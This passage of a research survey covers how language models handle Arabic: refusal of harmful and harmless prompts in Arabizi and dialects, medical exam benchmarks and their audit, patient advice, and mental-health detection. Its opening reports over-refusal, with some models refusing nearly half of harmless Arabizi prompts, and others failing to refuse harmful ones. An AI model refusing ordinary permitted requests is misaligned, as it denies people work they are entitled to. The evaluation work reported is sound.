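| ALLaM 7B | 10.8 / 94.8 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 5.8 / 93.3 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 |
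| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 |

Every model got worse at separating harmful from harmless requests in Arabizi. Fanar and the Qwen models failed to refuse most harmful prompts, while ALLaM and Llama refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Llama has the highest H, but much of it may come from refusing text it can't process properly. The changes in Egyptian and Levantine were mostly smaller, though ALLaM's B rose from 10.8% to 31.3% in Egyptian.

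Mixed training raised H in Arabizi by 5 to 13 points for all five models, but none reached 90%. For Llama, B rose by more than H, so the training made it refuse more often without improving its ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

The exact figures are doubtful. GPT-4o-mini produced the Arabizi prompts, and annotators found only 22 of 30 sampled prompts natural or mostly natural. The judge, Qwen3Guard, also has low accuracy in Arabizi, which adds uncertainty that the correction formula can't remove. If it had been right 77.5% of the time on both refusals and other answers, every observed rate would lie between 22.5% and 77.5%. Several rates in the table fall outside that range, so its error rate must differ between refusals and other answers, or between models.

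The drop in H for the Qwen models, from over 86% to 30% or less, is still too large for the judge's errors alone to explain. Some of their answers may have been confused rather than harmful, but the human check included only ten Arabizi answers of this kind, too few to tell. Zbib and colleagues suspect that the models needed harmful examples in Arabizi during training, but did not test a training mixture that included any.

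## Medical examination questions in Arabic

MedAraBench, a set of 24,883 multiple-choice questions from medical schools in the Arab world, is the main public test of medical knowledge in Arabic. The best published score rose from 76.5% in February 2026 to 94.7% in October. Most of that rise probably comes from removing faulty questions, which made up nearly a fifth of the test.

### From scanned papers to a dataset

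Abu-Daoud, Kharouf and colleagues (2026) built *MedAraBench* at New York University Abu Dhabi with doctors from Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. They gathered scans of exam papers from student-run social platforms and hired typists to copy them out, which gave 34,333 questions. Five researchers then checked the questions by hand and dropped more than a quarter for problems such as missing answers or duplicate options. The remaining questions are in MSA, have four to six options, and cover 19 specialties and five levels, one for each year of study. The team set aside 4,989 of them for testing and released the rest for training.

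Two thirds of the questions cover the basic sciences of anatomy, physiology, chemistry and physics, and cell and molecular biology, while 1.4% cover surgery and 0.5% emergency medicine. About 60% of the questions come from first-year exams. The questions average 38 characters, so few can describe a patient in any detail. A high score therefore mainly shows that a model knows what students learn before they treat patients.

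Two doctors, each with more than 20 years of experience, reviewed 378 of the test questions. They rated medical accuracy favourably only 72% of the time, and 40% of the time for the 15 microbiology questions. They agreed on 82% of the questions (kappa 0.56). Abu-Daoud and colleagues call the data high-quality, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The ratings were an early sign that many of the answer keys might be wrong, although a poorly rated question can still be useful, since it may contain an outdated detail and still have one clearly best option.

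In the first results, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 led the 16 models with 76.5% and 76.4%, while ALLaM 7B got 44.7% and Command R7B Arabic got 38.1%. GPT-5 did best on fifth-year questions (79.9%) and worst on third-year ones (66.4%), whereas ALLaM fell from 47.5% in the first year to 31.6% in the fifth. ALLaM was thus weakest on the more clinical material, which its overall score hardly reflects.

### Translated exams

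Before MedAraBench, researchers mostly had to translate English tests. *Bridging Language Barriers in Healthcare* (Saadi, Raha and colleagues, 2025) used Arabic versions of four collections: MedQA (from American licensing exams), MedMCQA (from Indian medical exams), PubMedQA (questions about research papers) and the medical subjects of MMLU. Language models translated the questions, and people corrected the translations.

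Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.2% on MedQA in English and 56.6% in Arabic translation. Translation mistakes would lower only the Arabic score, so this comparison may overstate how much weaker the model is in Arabic. The questions also follow American medical training, and even a good translation covers the same diseases, drugs and procedures.

The team then translated the Arabic questions back into English before giving them to Llama. With Qwen2.5 72B as the translator, the MedQA score rose to 71.3%, closing about two thirds of the gap. With an older specialised translation system, it fell to 40.8%, well below the result for untranslated Arabic, because of mistranslations. For example, one question asks what size of cannula, a thin tube inserted into a vein, suits a patient who needs a rapid blood transfusion. The older system translated "cannula" as "bottle" and turned the sizes into meaningless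 units.

### What fine-tuning on medical text achieved

Saadi and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on different mixes of Arabic and English medical data, each with about 470 million tokens. The table shows some of their results on the Arabic tests, as percentages of correct answers. "Base" models had only been pretrained, while "chat" models could already follow instructions.

| Model and test | Before | All Arabic | Half and half | All English |
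|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base, PubMedQA | 34.4 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| 8B base, MedQA | 27.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 8B chat, MedQA | 29.5 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 30.2 |
| 8B chat, MMLU | 46.4 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| 70B base, MMLU | 55.8 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| 70B chat, MedQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| 70B chat, PubMedQA | 79.4 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 48.2 |

The largest gain, on PubMedQA, probably has little to do with Arabic medicine. Training on English alone raised that score by 27 points, so the base model seems mostly to have learned how to do the task. The chat models could already do it, and their scores rose only a little or fell. No single mixture of training data was best for every test.

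Saadi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not be enough and that models may need more pretraining in the new language. That is plausible, but their Arabic data was a weak test of the idea. Only about 2% of its tokens came from collections originally in Arabic. The rest was translated from English, and about half of the total was translated machine-written questions and answers.

Abu-Daoud and colleagues report a clearer success from training on real Arabic exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.0% to 32.0% on MedAraBench after training on the collection's other questions. However, the starting figure cannot be right as a measure of knowledge. Random guessing would score 24.0%, and the paper's own breakdown shows the untrained model scoring at least 25% in every year of study, so its average can't be 17.0%. The breakdown implies an overall score of about 34%, in which case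 the training did not help.

### The same questions in Arabic and English

Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate the effect of language from that of medical knowledge in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*. They translated the MedAraBench test with Google Translate and gave six open models the questions in both languages. Three of the models (Meditron, Med42 and MedGemma) had extra medical training, mostly in English. The last two columns give the scores when the prompt asked for a short explanation before the answer.

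| Model | Arabic | English | Gap | Arabic, explained | English, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.5 | 63.6 | 45.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.2 | 52.3 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Meditron 3 70B | 51.1 | 58.5 | 7.4 | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 50.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 | 49.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1 | 57.6 | 15.5 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Med42 70B | 33.6 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 29.0 | 33.4 |

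DeepSeek, an open model, does equally well in both languages. Its tokenizer produces 2.4 tokens per Arabic word, about as many as Llama's, so splitting words into many tokens can't be the main cause of the gap in the other models.

The team also looked at difficulty for the best and worst models, DeepSeek and Med42. Both did worse on questions from the third year onwards than on earlier ones, and the drop was larger in Arabic, especially for Med42. Long questions also reduced accuracy more in Arabic. Abouzahir and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the basic knowledge but handle Arabic less reliably as questions become harder. It could equally mean that advanced medical terms are rarer in the models' Arabic training text.

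The size of the gap is much less certain than it looks in the table. Llama 3.3 70B got 42.1% in Arabic here, but 54.7% in the original MedAraBench paper and 46.8% in a later one from the same research group. Using the 54.7% score would shrink its gap from 15.5 points to about 3. Abouzahir and colleagues ran the 70B models in a compressed form and allowed only four tokens for an answer, so a model that began with a polite phrase would have run out of space before giving the letter. If models do this more often in Arabic, part of the gap comes from how they phrase answers rather than what they know about medicine.

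Machine translation affects the comparison in both directions. Nobody checked the English questions, so translation errors probably lowered the models' English scores and made the gap look smaller. The bias in the MedQA comparison ran the other way, because there the Arabic was the translation. But translation can also make a question easier. Arabic medical vocabulary is not standardised, so one organ or disease may have several names. If Google Translate replaces a rare Arabic term with the usual English one, the model doesn't have to recognise the rare term, and its English score depends partly on Google Translate.

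The results with explanations are weak evidence on whether reasoning helps, because the models were limited to 70 tokens, enough for roughly 30 Arabic words. An explanation that filled that space would have left no room for the answer, which could account for DeepSeek's 17-point drop in English. Abouzahir and colleagues also read the outputs and found that models often gave a sensible explanation and then chose the wrong letter.

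### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a follow-up by the same research group, examines the internal workings of Mistral Small. The model gave wrong answers in Arabic to 29.6% of the questions it answered correctly in English. The paper treats these as cases where the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it.

Part of that figure is noise, because the reverse also happened. Mistral got 57.8% right in English and 50.8% right in Arabic, so the proportions of all questions must have been roughly:

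- right in both languages: 57.8% × (1 − 0.296) ≈ 40.7%
- right in English only: 17.1%
- right in Arabic only: 50.8% − 40.7% ≈ 10.1%

The model therefore failed in English on about a fifth of the questions it got right in Arabic. Lucky guesses and translation errors must explain many of the mismatches in both directions.

The internal measurements are better evidence. A language model processes text in layers, and a tool called a tuned lens estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at each one. On questions that Mistral got right only in English, the correct option became about as probable in Arabic as in English in the middle layers, but its probability in Arabic fell in the later layers. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state for the Arabic question with its state for the English version, one layer at a time. From layer 24 onwards, this recovered more than 80%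 of the difference. Some recovery is expected because a late English state already contains much of the English answer, but the drop in the later Arabic layers is harder to dismiss.

This diagnosis led to a different kind of fine-tuning. The team used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data was again the MedAraBench training questions:

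| Method for Mistral Small | MedAraBench | Medical questions in AraSTEM |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.6 | 62.6 |
| Translate the questions into English | 57.8 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| LoRA that also aligns Arabic with English | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| The same, in selected layers only | 62.1 | 65.1 |

Ordinary LoRA lowered the model's score by 10 points. The aligned version, which also trains the model to make its internal predictions for an Arabic question resemble those for the English translation, gained more than 9 points. Choosing the layers added only 0.2 points on MedAraBench, far less than the margin of error, though it helped more on AraSTEM. Translating the questions into English worked best on AraSTEM, so a hospital with an older English-centred model might get most of the benefit from a good translator, without any training.

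### How sure the models are of wrong answers

A doctor could still use an unreliable model if its stated confidence helped identify the answers likely to be wrong. Abouzahir and colleagues asked their models to state their confidence and found that, in both languages, the more confident answers were less accurate on average.

The probability a model gives each option also indicates its confidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured this for Qwen2.5 7B and the 7B Jais-adapted chat model. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 99% on 54.6% of the Arabic questions, but only 52.0% of those answers matched the answer key. Dividing the model's scores by one fixed number before converting them to probabilities removed about 93% of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

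The corrected probabilities match the models' actual accuracy more closely but are not much more useful. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability 65% of the time for Qwen and 58% for Jais-adapted, compared with 50% by chance. For a 90% chance of including the correct option, a list needed an average of 3.3 options per question for Qwen and 3.7 for Jais-adapted, which rules out very little because most questions have four.

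Jais-adapted also chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions. When Mariya counted only Latin letters as answers, not Arabic ones, the model's choice changed on 35% of the questions and the share of C fell to 29%. Its accuracy went from 30.8% to 29.7%. Since so many answers changed with little effect on accuracy, the model was probably guessing most of the time.

### Scores in late 2026

*Jais 3* reports the most recent scores, which cover the 4,031 questions left after its developers' audit. Models without a reasoning mode have only one score.

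| Model | Little or no reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 41.6 | – |
| ALLaM 7B | 49.1 | – |
| Fanar 1 9B | 50.7 | – |
| Jais 2 70B | 52.6 | – |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 60.7 | – |
| Jais 3 0.9B | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 33.0 | 54.3 |
| Jais 3 3.7B | 57.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.5 | 74.1 |
| Jais 3 7B | 55.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Jais 3 32B | 70.5 | 87.0 |
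| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.2 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| Jais 3 375B | 72.7 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 94.7 |

The older Arabic-centric models score between 42% and 53%, and the general Falcon-H1 34B scores 61%. Jais 3 32B scores 87%, and the strongest open multilingual models score 87% to 91%. Age and reasoning explain most of the difference, as they do on the general knowledge tests.

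Reasoning accounts for nearly two thirds of Jais 3 7B's improvement over Jais 2 8B. The newer model leads by 36.7 points at high effort but by 13.4 at low effort, when it barely reasons. The remaining 13 points come from newer data and training.

Newer models outscore ALLaM 7B even without reasoning. At low effort, Qwen3.5 9B leads ALLaM by more than 10 points and Gemma 4 12B leads it by 26. But ALLaM and Qwen tied at low effort on the school exams in ArabicMMLU. ALLaM appears to have fallen further behind newer models in medicine than in Arabic school subjects, perhaps because they were trained on much more scientific text in all languages.

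Origin makes little difference to the scores of models with similar age, size and reasoning. On the unaudited test, *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* measured 43.8% for ALLaM 7B, 37.9% for Jais 2 8B and 37.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and Mariya measured 43.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. The two Arabic-centric models, ALLaM and Jais, therefore cover about the same range as the two multilingual ones. Among the 2026 models at high effort, Jais 3 ties with Qwen at 4B and trails the best open model in every other size group by 1 to 6 points. At small sizes, Jais 3 has a large advantage on Islamic inheritance and grammar, but not on anatomy and biochemistry, which are much the same in every language.

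At low effort, Gemma 4 31B's score drops by 3 points and Jais 3 32B's by 16.5, so Gemma would be the safer choice for a medical service that needs quick answers.

### What the audit removed

The audit removed 896 of the 4,927 medical questions (18.2%), more than three times the rate for all the tests together. The reviewers attributed the fault to the answer key in 52% of cases, the options in 27% and the question in 21%. About 12% of the removed items were garbled or malformed.

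The removal raised the score of Jais 3 375B by 13.72 points, from 75.79% to 89.51%. These figures are enough to calculate how the model did on the removed questions:

- correct before the audit: 75.79% of 4,927 ≈ 3,734
- correct after the audit: 89.51% of 4,031 ≈ 3,608
- correct among the removed items: 3,734 − 3,608 = 126, or 14% of 896

Guessing would have given about 24%, or 215 correct answers. Jais 3 got 89 fewer, a gap far too large to be bad luck, and the most likely cause is wrong answer keys. If it scored zero on the 52% of items with a faulty key, it must have scored about 29% on the rest, which is close to the guessing rate.

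The figure is also low because the developers reviewed only questions that some strong model had missed. They may have removed some valid but difficult questions, particularly where an exam follows a local textbook that was not in the three reviewing models' training data. The doctors' ratings, which did not depend on any model's answers, make it unlikely that this happened on a large scale. The doctors gave poor marks for accuracy 28% of the time, a larger share than the audit removed.

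The earlier QIMMA review, which left the same 4,927 medical questions, missed nearly all of this. Mariya reached that number by deleting 32 mechanically broken rows from the 4,959 in the released file: one with an empty question, 21 with answer keys that were not option letters and 10 with keys that pointed to an empty option. QIMMA's screening therefore probably removed little more than a simple program could have found, whereas spotting wrong answers in well-formed questions takes medical knowledge.

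### How to read older medical scores

Jais 3 375B appeared to make 1,193 mistakes on the original test, and 770 of them, or 65%, were on questions that the audit removed. Published scores from before October 2026 contain the same distortion. For a strong model, a rough conversion assumes that it also matched the key on 14% of the faulty items:

*audited score* ≈ (*old score* − 0.182 × 14%) / 0.818

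This raises GPT-5's score from 76.4% to about 90%. The true figure could be higher, because the prompt in the MedAraBench paper told models to answer A, B, C or D, although about a fifth of the questions have a fifth option. Abu-Daoud and colleagues wrote that the best score fell short of expert level and left clear room for improvement. But they had no doctors' scores to compare it with, and even a doctor who answered every question correctly would have lost many points on this test.

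Weak models' scores rise much less after the audit, since their answers to the valid questions were often guesses too. ALLaM went from about 44% in the earlier papers to 49%, and Jais 2 8B from 38% to 42%, though the prompts also differed. Old results thus understate the gap between strong and weak models. Comparing audited scores with older ones can mislead by up to 14 points on these medical questions, versus about four on ArabicMMLU.

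The gap between English and Arabic scores in the old results was probably also too small. Questions with a wrong answer key are faulty in both languages, so they add little to the gap but still count in the average. If they added nothing, the gap on the valid questions would be 1.22 times the published one (1/0.818), and Mistral's would rise from 7.5 points to about 9.

The audit did not cover the training questions, which come from the same exam papers and probably have a similar share of wrong answer keys. Fine-tuning a model on them is likely to teach it some incorrect medical information, which may be one reason ordinary LoRA made Mistral worse.

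## Patient questions and mental health in Arabic

Patients ask chatbots open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones, and a reply can be right about the illness but wrong about the dose. Few tests measure how well models handle such questions in Arabic, and most are small. The main competition in the field scored open answers by their similarity to a reference answer, a measure that barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. In the most useful recent study with human graders, 14% of Arabic answers about diabetes drugs contradicted medical guidelines or gave harmful advice.

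### The AraHealthQA competition

*AraHealthQA 2025* (Alhuzali, Al-Eisawi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with one track on mental health and one on general medicine. The mental health track uses MentalQA, which contains 500 real patient questions with doctors' answers, 150 of them for testing. The general track has two tests of 100 questions each.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best result |
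|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health: label the type of question | Weighted F1 | 0.24 | 0.61 (mucAI) |
| Mental health: label the strategy of an answer | Weighted F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 (Sindbad, MarsadLab) |
| Mental health: answer the question | BERTScore | – | 0.679 (RetAug) |
| General: choose an option | Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.77 (NYUAD) |
| General: answer freely | BERTScore | 0.844 | 0.873 (MedGapGab) |

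The question types include diagnosis, treatment and healthy living. The answer strategies are information, direct guidance and emotional support, and one answer can combine several. To label questions, the mucAI team had a language model propose labels with reasons, looked up similar questions, and reconciled the two in a final check. Sindbad's team added training examples for the rarer strategies and searched automatically for better prompts. RetAug retrieved relevant passages and gave them to a fine-tuned 14B model, which wrote the answer.

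*Benchmarking the Medical Understanding and Reasoning of Large Language Models* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025) describes the winning multiple-choice entry, from New York University Abu Dhabi. It took a majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all closed models. An Arabic prompt told each model to reason step by step and rule out wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% on its own, and voting added only one more correct answer. Teams could submit up to 15 times and only their best score counted, so a one-point lead means even less.

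The winning system's 77% is probably closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. The questions come from regional medical exams, like those in MedAraBench, where an audit later removed 18% of the items. If a similar share of this test's items are faulty, and the system matched the answer key on 14% of the faulty ones, as Jais 3 375B did in MedAraBench, it would have scored about 91% on the valid items.

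The Arabic-centric models did much worse. ALLaM 7B got 39%, Falcon Arabic got 38% and Fanar 1 got 31%. All three are small and do not reason before answering. GPT-4o, a much larger model without a reasoning mode, got 57%, so the gap is not evidence that Arabic training is bad for medical knowledge.

### Why similarity scores barely separate the answers

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each piece of a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For each piece of the answer, a program finds the most similar piece of the reference and averages these similarities (precision, *P*). It then does the same from the reference to the answer (recall, *R*) and combines the two:

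BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Every word counts about equally, although one word can decide whether an answer is safe. Take these invented answers to a patient who uses insulin:

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Take 4 units of insulin before the evening meal, and do not take it if you skip the meal. |
| Wrong dose | Take 40 units of insulin before the evening meal, and do not take it if you skip the meal. |
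| Missing negation | Take 4 units of insulin before the evening meal, and take it if you skip the meal. |
| Safe paraphrase | Four units with dinner are enough. No dinner, no injection. |

If identical words have a similarity of 1 and each changed or missing word has 0.5, both dangerous answers score about 0.97. The safe paraphrase would score lower because few of its words match. In Arabic the negation can be even easier to miss, since "do not" is often the two-letter word *lā*.

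In the general track, the five teams that described their systems scored between 0.862 and 0.873. AlDahoul and Zaki's results show how little such differences mean, because they ran several models on both the multiple-choice and the open questions:

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | BERTScore on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 0.858 |
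| ALLaM 7B | 39 | 0.843 |
| Falcon 3 7B (general version) | 36 | 0.849 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 31 | 0.840 |

GPT-4o-mini trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on multiple-choice questions but by only 0.006 in BERTScore. Changing the prompt affected BERTScore more than changing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.811 when the prompt asked it to elaborate on mechanisms and clinical significance, and 0.864 when the prompt asked for a short answer in Modern Standard Arabic without explanations. Some of the gain may come from the language, because the first prompt did not ask for Arabic. But BERTScore also seems to favour short answers, even though a worried patient may need the explanation.

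AlDahoul and Zaki acknowledge that BERTScore often gives similar values to different answers. Alhuzali and colleagues say that models with fairly high scores often failed to give culturally sensitive answers about mental health, and they want clinicians and native speakers to take part in future evaluations.

A language model judge can better distinguish good answers from poor ones when it is given medical criteria. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages that do not include Arabic, a language model rated each open-ended answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including clinical appropriateness and safety. The share of answers with an average below 3 ranged from 10% in English to 60% in Zulu. Two medical experts checked every translated question.

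HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) presents a Japanese version that clinicians reviewed. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no HealthBench results for Arabic.

### Advice on diabetes drugs during Ramadan

Many Muslims with diabetes fast in Ramadan even when their religion exempts them. Someone who takes the usual insulin dose and then eats nothing until sunset can develop dangerously low blood sugar, so a wrong answer about dose or timing can harm the patient.

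Pharmacy researchers at King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in March 2026. Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, wrote 23 questions as a patient or relative might ask them. They put each one to every chatbot in Arabic and English and repeated this two weeks later, which gave 276 answers. They then graded the answers against an international guideline on diabetes and Ramadan. Each chatbot gave 46 answers per language:

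| Chatbot | Fully consistent, English | Fully consistent, Arabic | Harmful or contradictory, English | Harmful or contradictory, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Copilot | 38 | 37 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 36 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 106 (76.8%) | 107 (77.5%) | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

The study's statistical model showed no significant effect of language on accuracy (*p* = 0.79), but this is weak evidence that Arabic users face no extra risk. The model tests for an overall shift along the scale from harmful to fully consistent. Slightly more of the Arabic answers were fully consistent and noticeably more were harmful, so the two differences partly cancel out. Comparing only the shares of harmful answers gives a *p* of about 0.12, so the higher rate in Arabic could still be chance, but it is worth testing in a larger study.

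"Harmful or contradictory" is also a broad category. Gemini's Arabic answers averaged 2.98 out of 3 for safety, which means that 45 of the 46 got the top rating, including at least seven of the eight classed as "harmful or contradictory". Those answers may have departed from the guideline in ways that the grader did not consider dangerous. Alomair and colleagues don't break these errors down by type. The omissions they mention include advice on checking blood sugar, drinking enough and knowing when to break the fast.

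Answers to only 67% of the repeated questions received the same accuracy grade on both dates. Some of the variation may come from the grading, since each answer got a single score from an evaluator who knew which chatbot had written it.

Alomair and colleagues cite a comparison less favourable to Arabic, a study of infectious diseases in which four AI models were rated "excellent" in English but only "above average" in Arabic. An older study, *Assessment of ChatGPT-generated medical Arabic responses*, used more graders. Ten Saudi specialists independently rated answers about fatty liver disease for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The answers came from ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023, so the ratings are weak evidence about current models.

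### Finding signs of depression in social media posts

Egypt has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, about half the global median, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Zahran, Fouda and colleagues, 2025). Software that detects signs of mental illness in people's writing might help some of them get care sooner.

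The team tested eight models on Arabic posts about depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and on English posts that they translated into Arabic. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a model identifies correctly. They divided each model's score on a dataset by the best score on that dataset. Averaged over the Arabic datasets, this ratio was 92% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE, 91% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 70% for the 13B Jais, which came last. Jais is an early model, and in some tests it often failed to follow the required answer format, so its rank does not reflect only its knowledge of Arabic or of mental illness.

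Format also affected other models' scores. A more structured prompt raised scores by an average of 14.5 points on tasks with several possible disorders, but this advantage disappeared when the team counted only posts for which both prompts produced a usable answer.

The labels are the bigger weakness. For most of the Arabic datasets, nobody reported whether the annotators had clinical training, and one began with an automatic keyword search. A model can do well on such data by recognising words like "depressed", without distinguishing a passing complaint from an illness. When the models misjudged the severity of a condition in the Arabic translations, they overestimated it about nine times out of ten.

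Small classifiers remain common for this work. *CARMA* (2025) labels Arabic Reddit posts by users' self-reported diagnoses, and its best classifier reached an F1 of 0.83 for anxiety. *MentalMARBERT* (2026) further trains three existing Arabic models on tweets about mental health, then trains them to distinguish disorders. Neither task tests whether a model can respond well to the person who wrote the post.

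### Suicide risk in calls to a Lebanese helpline

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to actual care, using 383 Levantine Arabic calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. To protect callers, software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, and the researchers received only the resulting text.

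During a call, operators fill in a standard questionnaire with five items, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan for suicide. The team counted a call as high-risk if the operator had recorded a method, an intent or a plan. They fine-tuned five language models to predict this, once on the Arabic transcripts and once on machine translations into English. The test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The table shows how many of the 18 each model found:

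| Model | Arabic | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B (Arabic-centric) | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT-v2 70B (Arabic-centric) | 12 | 12 |

The largest AceGPT found two more high-risk calls in Arabic than Llama did, which is far too small a difference to show that Arabic-centric models are better at this. The evidence for translation is more convincing, since it helped four of the five models and made no difference to the fifth, but it comes from the same 18 calls. Llama raised six false alarms in English, while the largest AceGPT raised three in Arabic. Ma and colleagues would accept more false alarms, arguing that each one takes a supervisor a few minutes, whereas a missed call could do far more harm.

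AceGPT needed fine-tuning. Without it, the 70B version found none of the 18 high-risk calls, while Llama, also without fine-tuning, found 11 in English. The researchers counted unreadable answers as "no", so formatting may explain part of AceGPT's failure.

Milder risk was harder to detect. Both 70B models in the main comparison missed about a quarter of the callers who wished to be dead or had general suicidal thoughts. A small model based on MARBERT found 38 of 39 such callers, but it also flagged all 36 callers without these thoughts.

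The task may also be easier than it seems. If operators read out the questionnaire, the transcripts contain direct questions about suicide and the callers' answers to them. A model that can detect risk from those answers might miss it when someone writes to a chatbot unprompted.

### Suggested replies for crisis counsellors

Sahar is an online crisis service in Hebrew and Arabic that handles more than 50,000 chats a year. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) built a system to suggest replies to its volunteer counsellors, who would decide what to send. For the Arabic version, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on 800 chats that the counsellors had rated as effective. They tested it at almost 3,000 points in 200 other chats, comparing each suggestion with what the counsellor wrote.

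The fine-tuned model came much closer to the counsellors' wording than the untuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of shared word sequences, it scored 20.4 in Arabic, while the others scored below 1. It scored only 6.1 in Hebrew, although the Hebrew training set was larger. The Arabic-speaking counsellors probably use more stock phrases, which a model can learn to repeat.

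The researchers also checked whether the model chose the same kind of reply as the counsellor: reflecting a feeling, asking a question, making a suggestion, or something neutral. It did so 74% of the time in Arabic. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each kind is. If 60% of counsellors' replies were neutral, for example, a model that always replied neutrally would score 60%. A second model assigned the categories, and it was trained on labels from a language model that had been rather poor at recognising suggestions.

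In the published examples, the untuned Gemma recommends a mental health professional, while the fine-tuned model replies that it hears the person's disappointment and frustration. The second reply sounds more like a counsellor, but in an emergency the referral may matter more. Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures can't establish clinical safety, and no experts rated the suggestions. They also did not include an Arabic-centric model, so the study can't show whether one would have been a better starting point.

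### When someone discloses self-harm

A December 2026 search found no tests of how chatbots reply when a user discloses self-harm in Arabic. The closest studies cover other questions. The red-teaming test ASAS has a self-harm category, but its testers tried to elicit harmful answers, and a person in distress may not ask for anything harmful. The helpline study tests whether a model detects risk, not how it replies. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* examines ChatGPT's exchanges about mental health support in Arabic, focusing on communication errors.

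A proper test would include indirect statements of suicidal thoughts, because people often avoid naming suicide where it is taboo. Clinicians would judge whether the model asked about immediate danger and directed the user to local help. Lebanon's helpline number, 1564, is of little use to someone in Morocco, and a message in Modern Standard Arabic doesn't indicate the user's country.

### Dialect and use in real services

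Patients usually speak dialect, but only some of these studies use it:

| Study | Variety of Arabic |
|---|---|
| AraHealthQA, multiple choice | MSA |
| AraHealthQA, open questions | MSA, possibly with some dialect |
| Ramadan advice | Not stated; a native speaker wrote the questions |
| Fatty liver disease | Formal Arabic |
| Social media posts | Mixed; one set of 1,800 in Egyptian |
| Lebanese helpline | Spoken Levantine |
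| Sahar chats | Not stated |

*!MSA at AraHealthQA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), by the team that came second in both general tasks, describes the open AraHealthQA questions as being in MSA or dialect, while AlDahoul and Zaki describe the data as mainly MSA. The organisers published no separate scores for dialect and acknowledge that their data does not cover the full range of dialects. The collectors of the Egyptian posts translated some of them from English, so the posts are not entirely natural.

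None of these studies tested a model on the same patient question in both MSA and dialect. Jais 3's exam scores fell much further in dialect when the model barely reasoned, which suggests that the difference could matter. A free chatbot that answers quickly might misinterpret a symptom described in Sudanese Arabic that it would interpret correctly in MSA.

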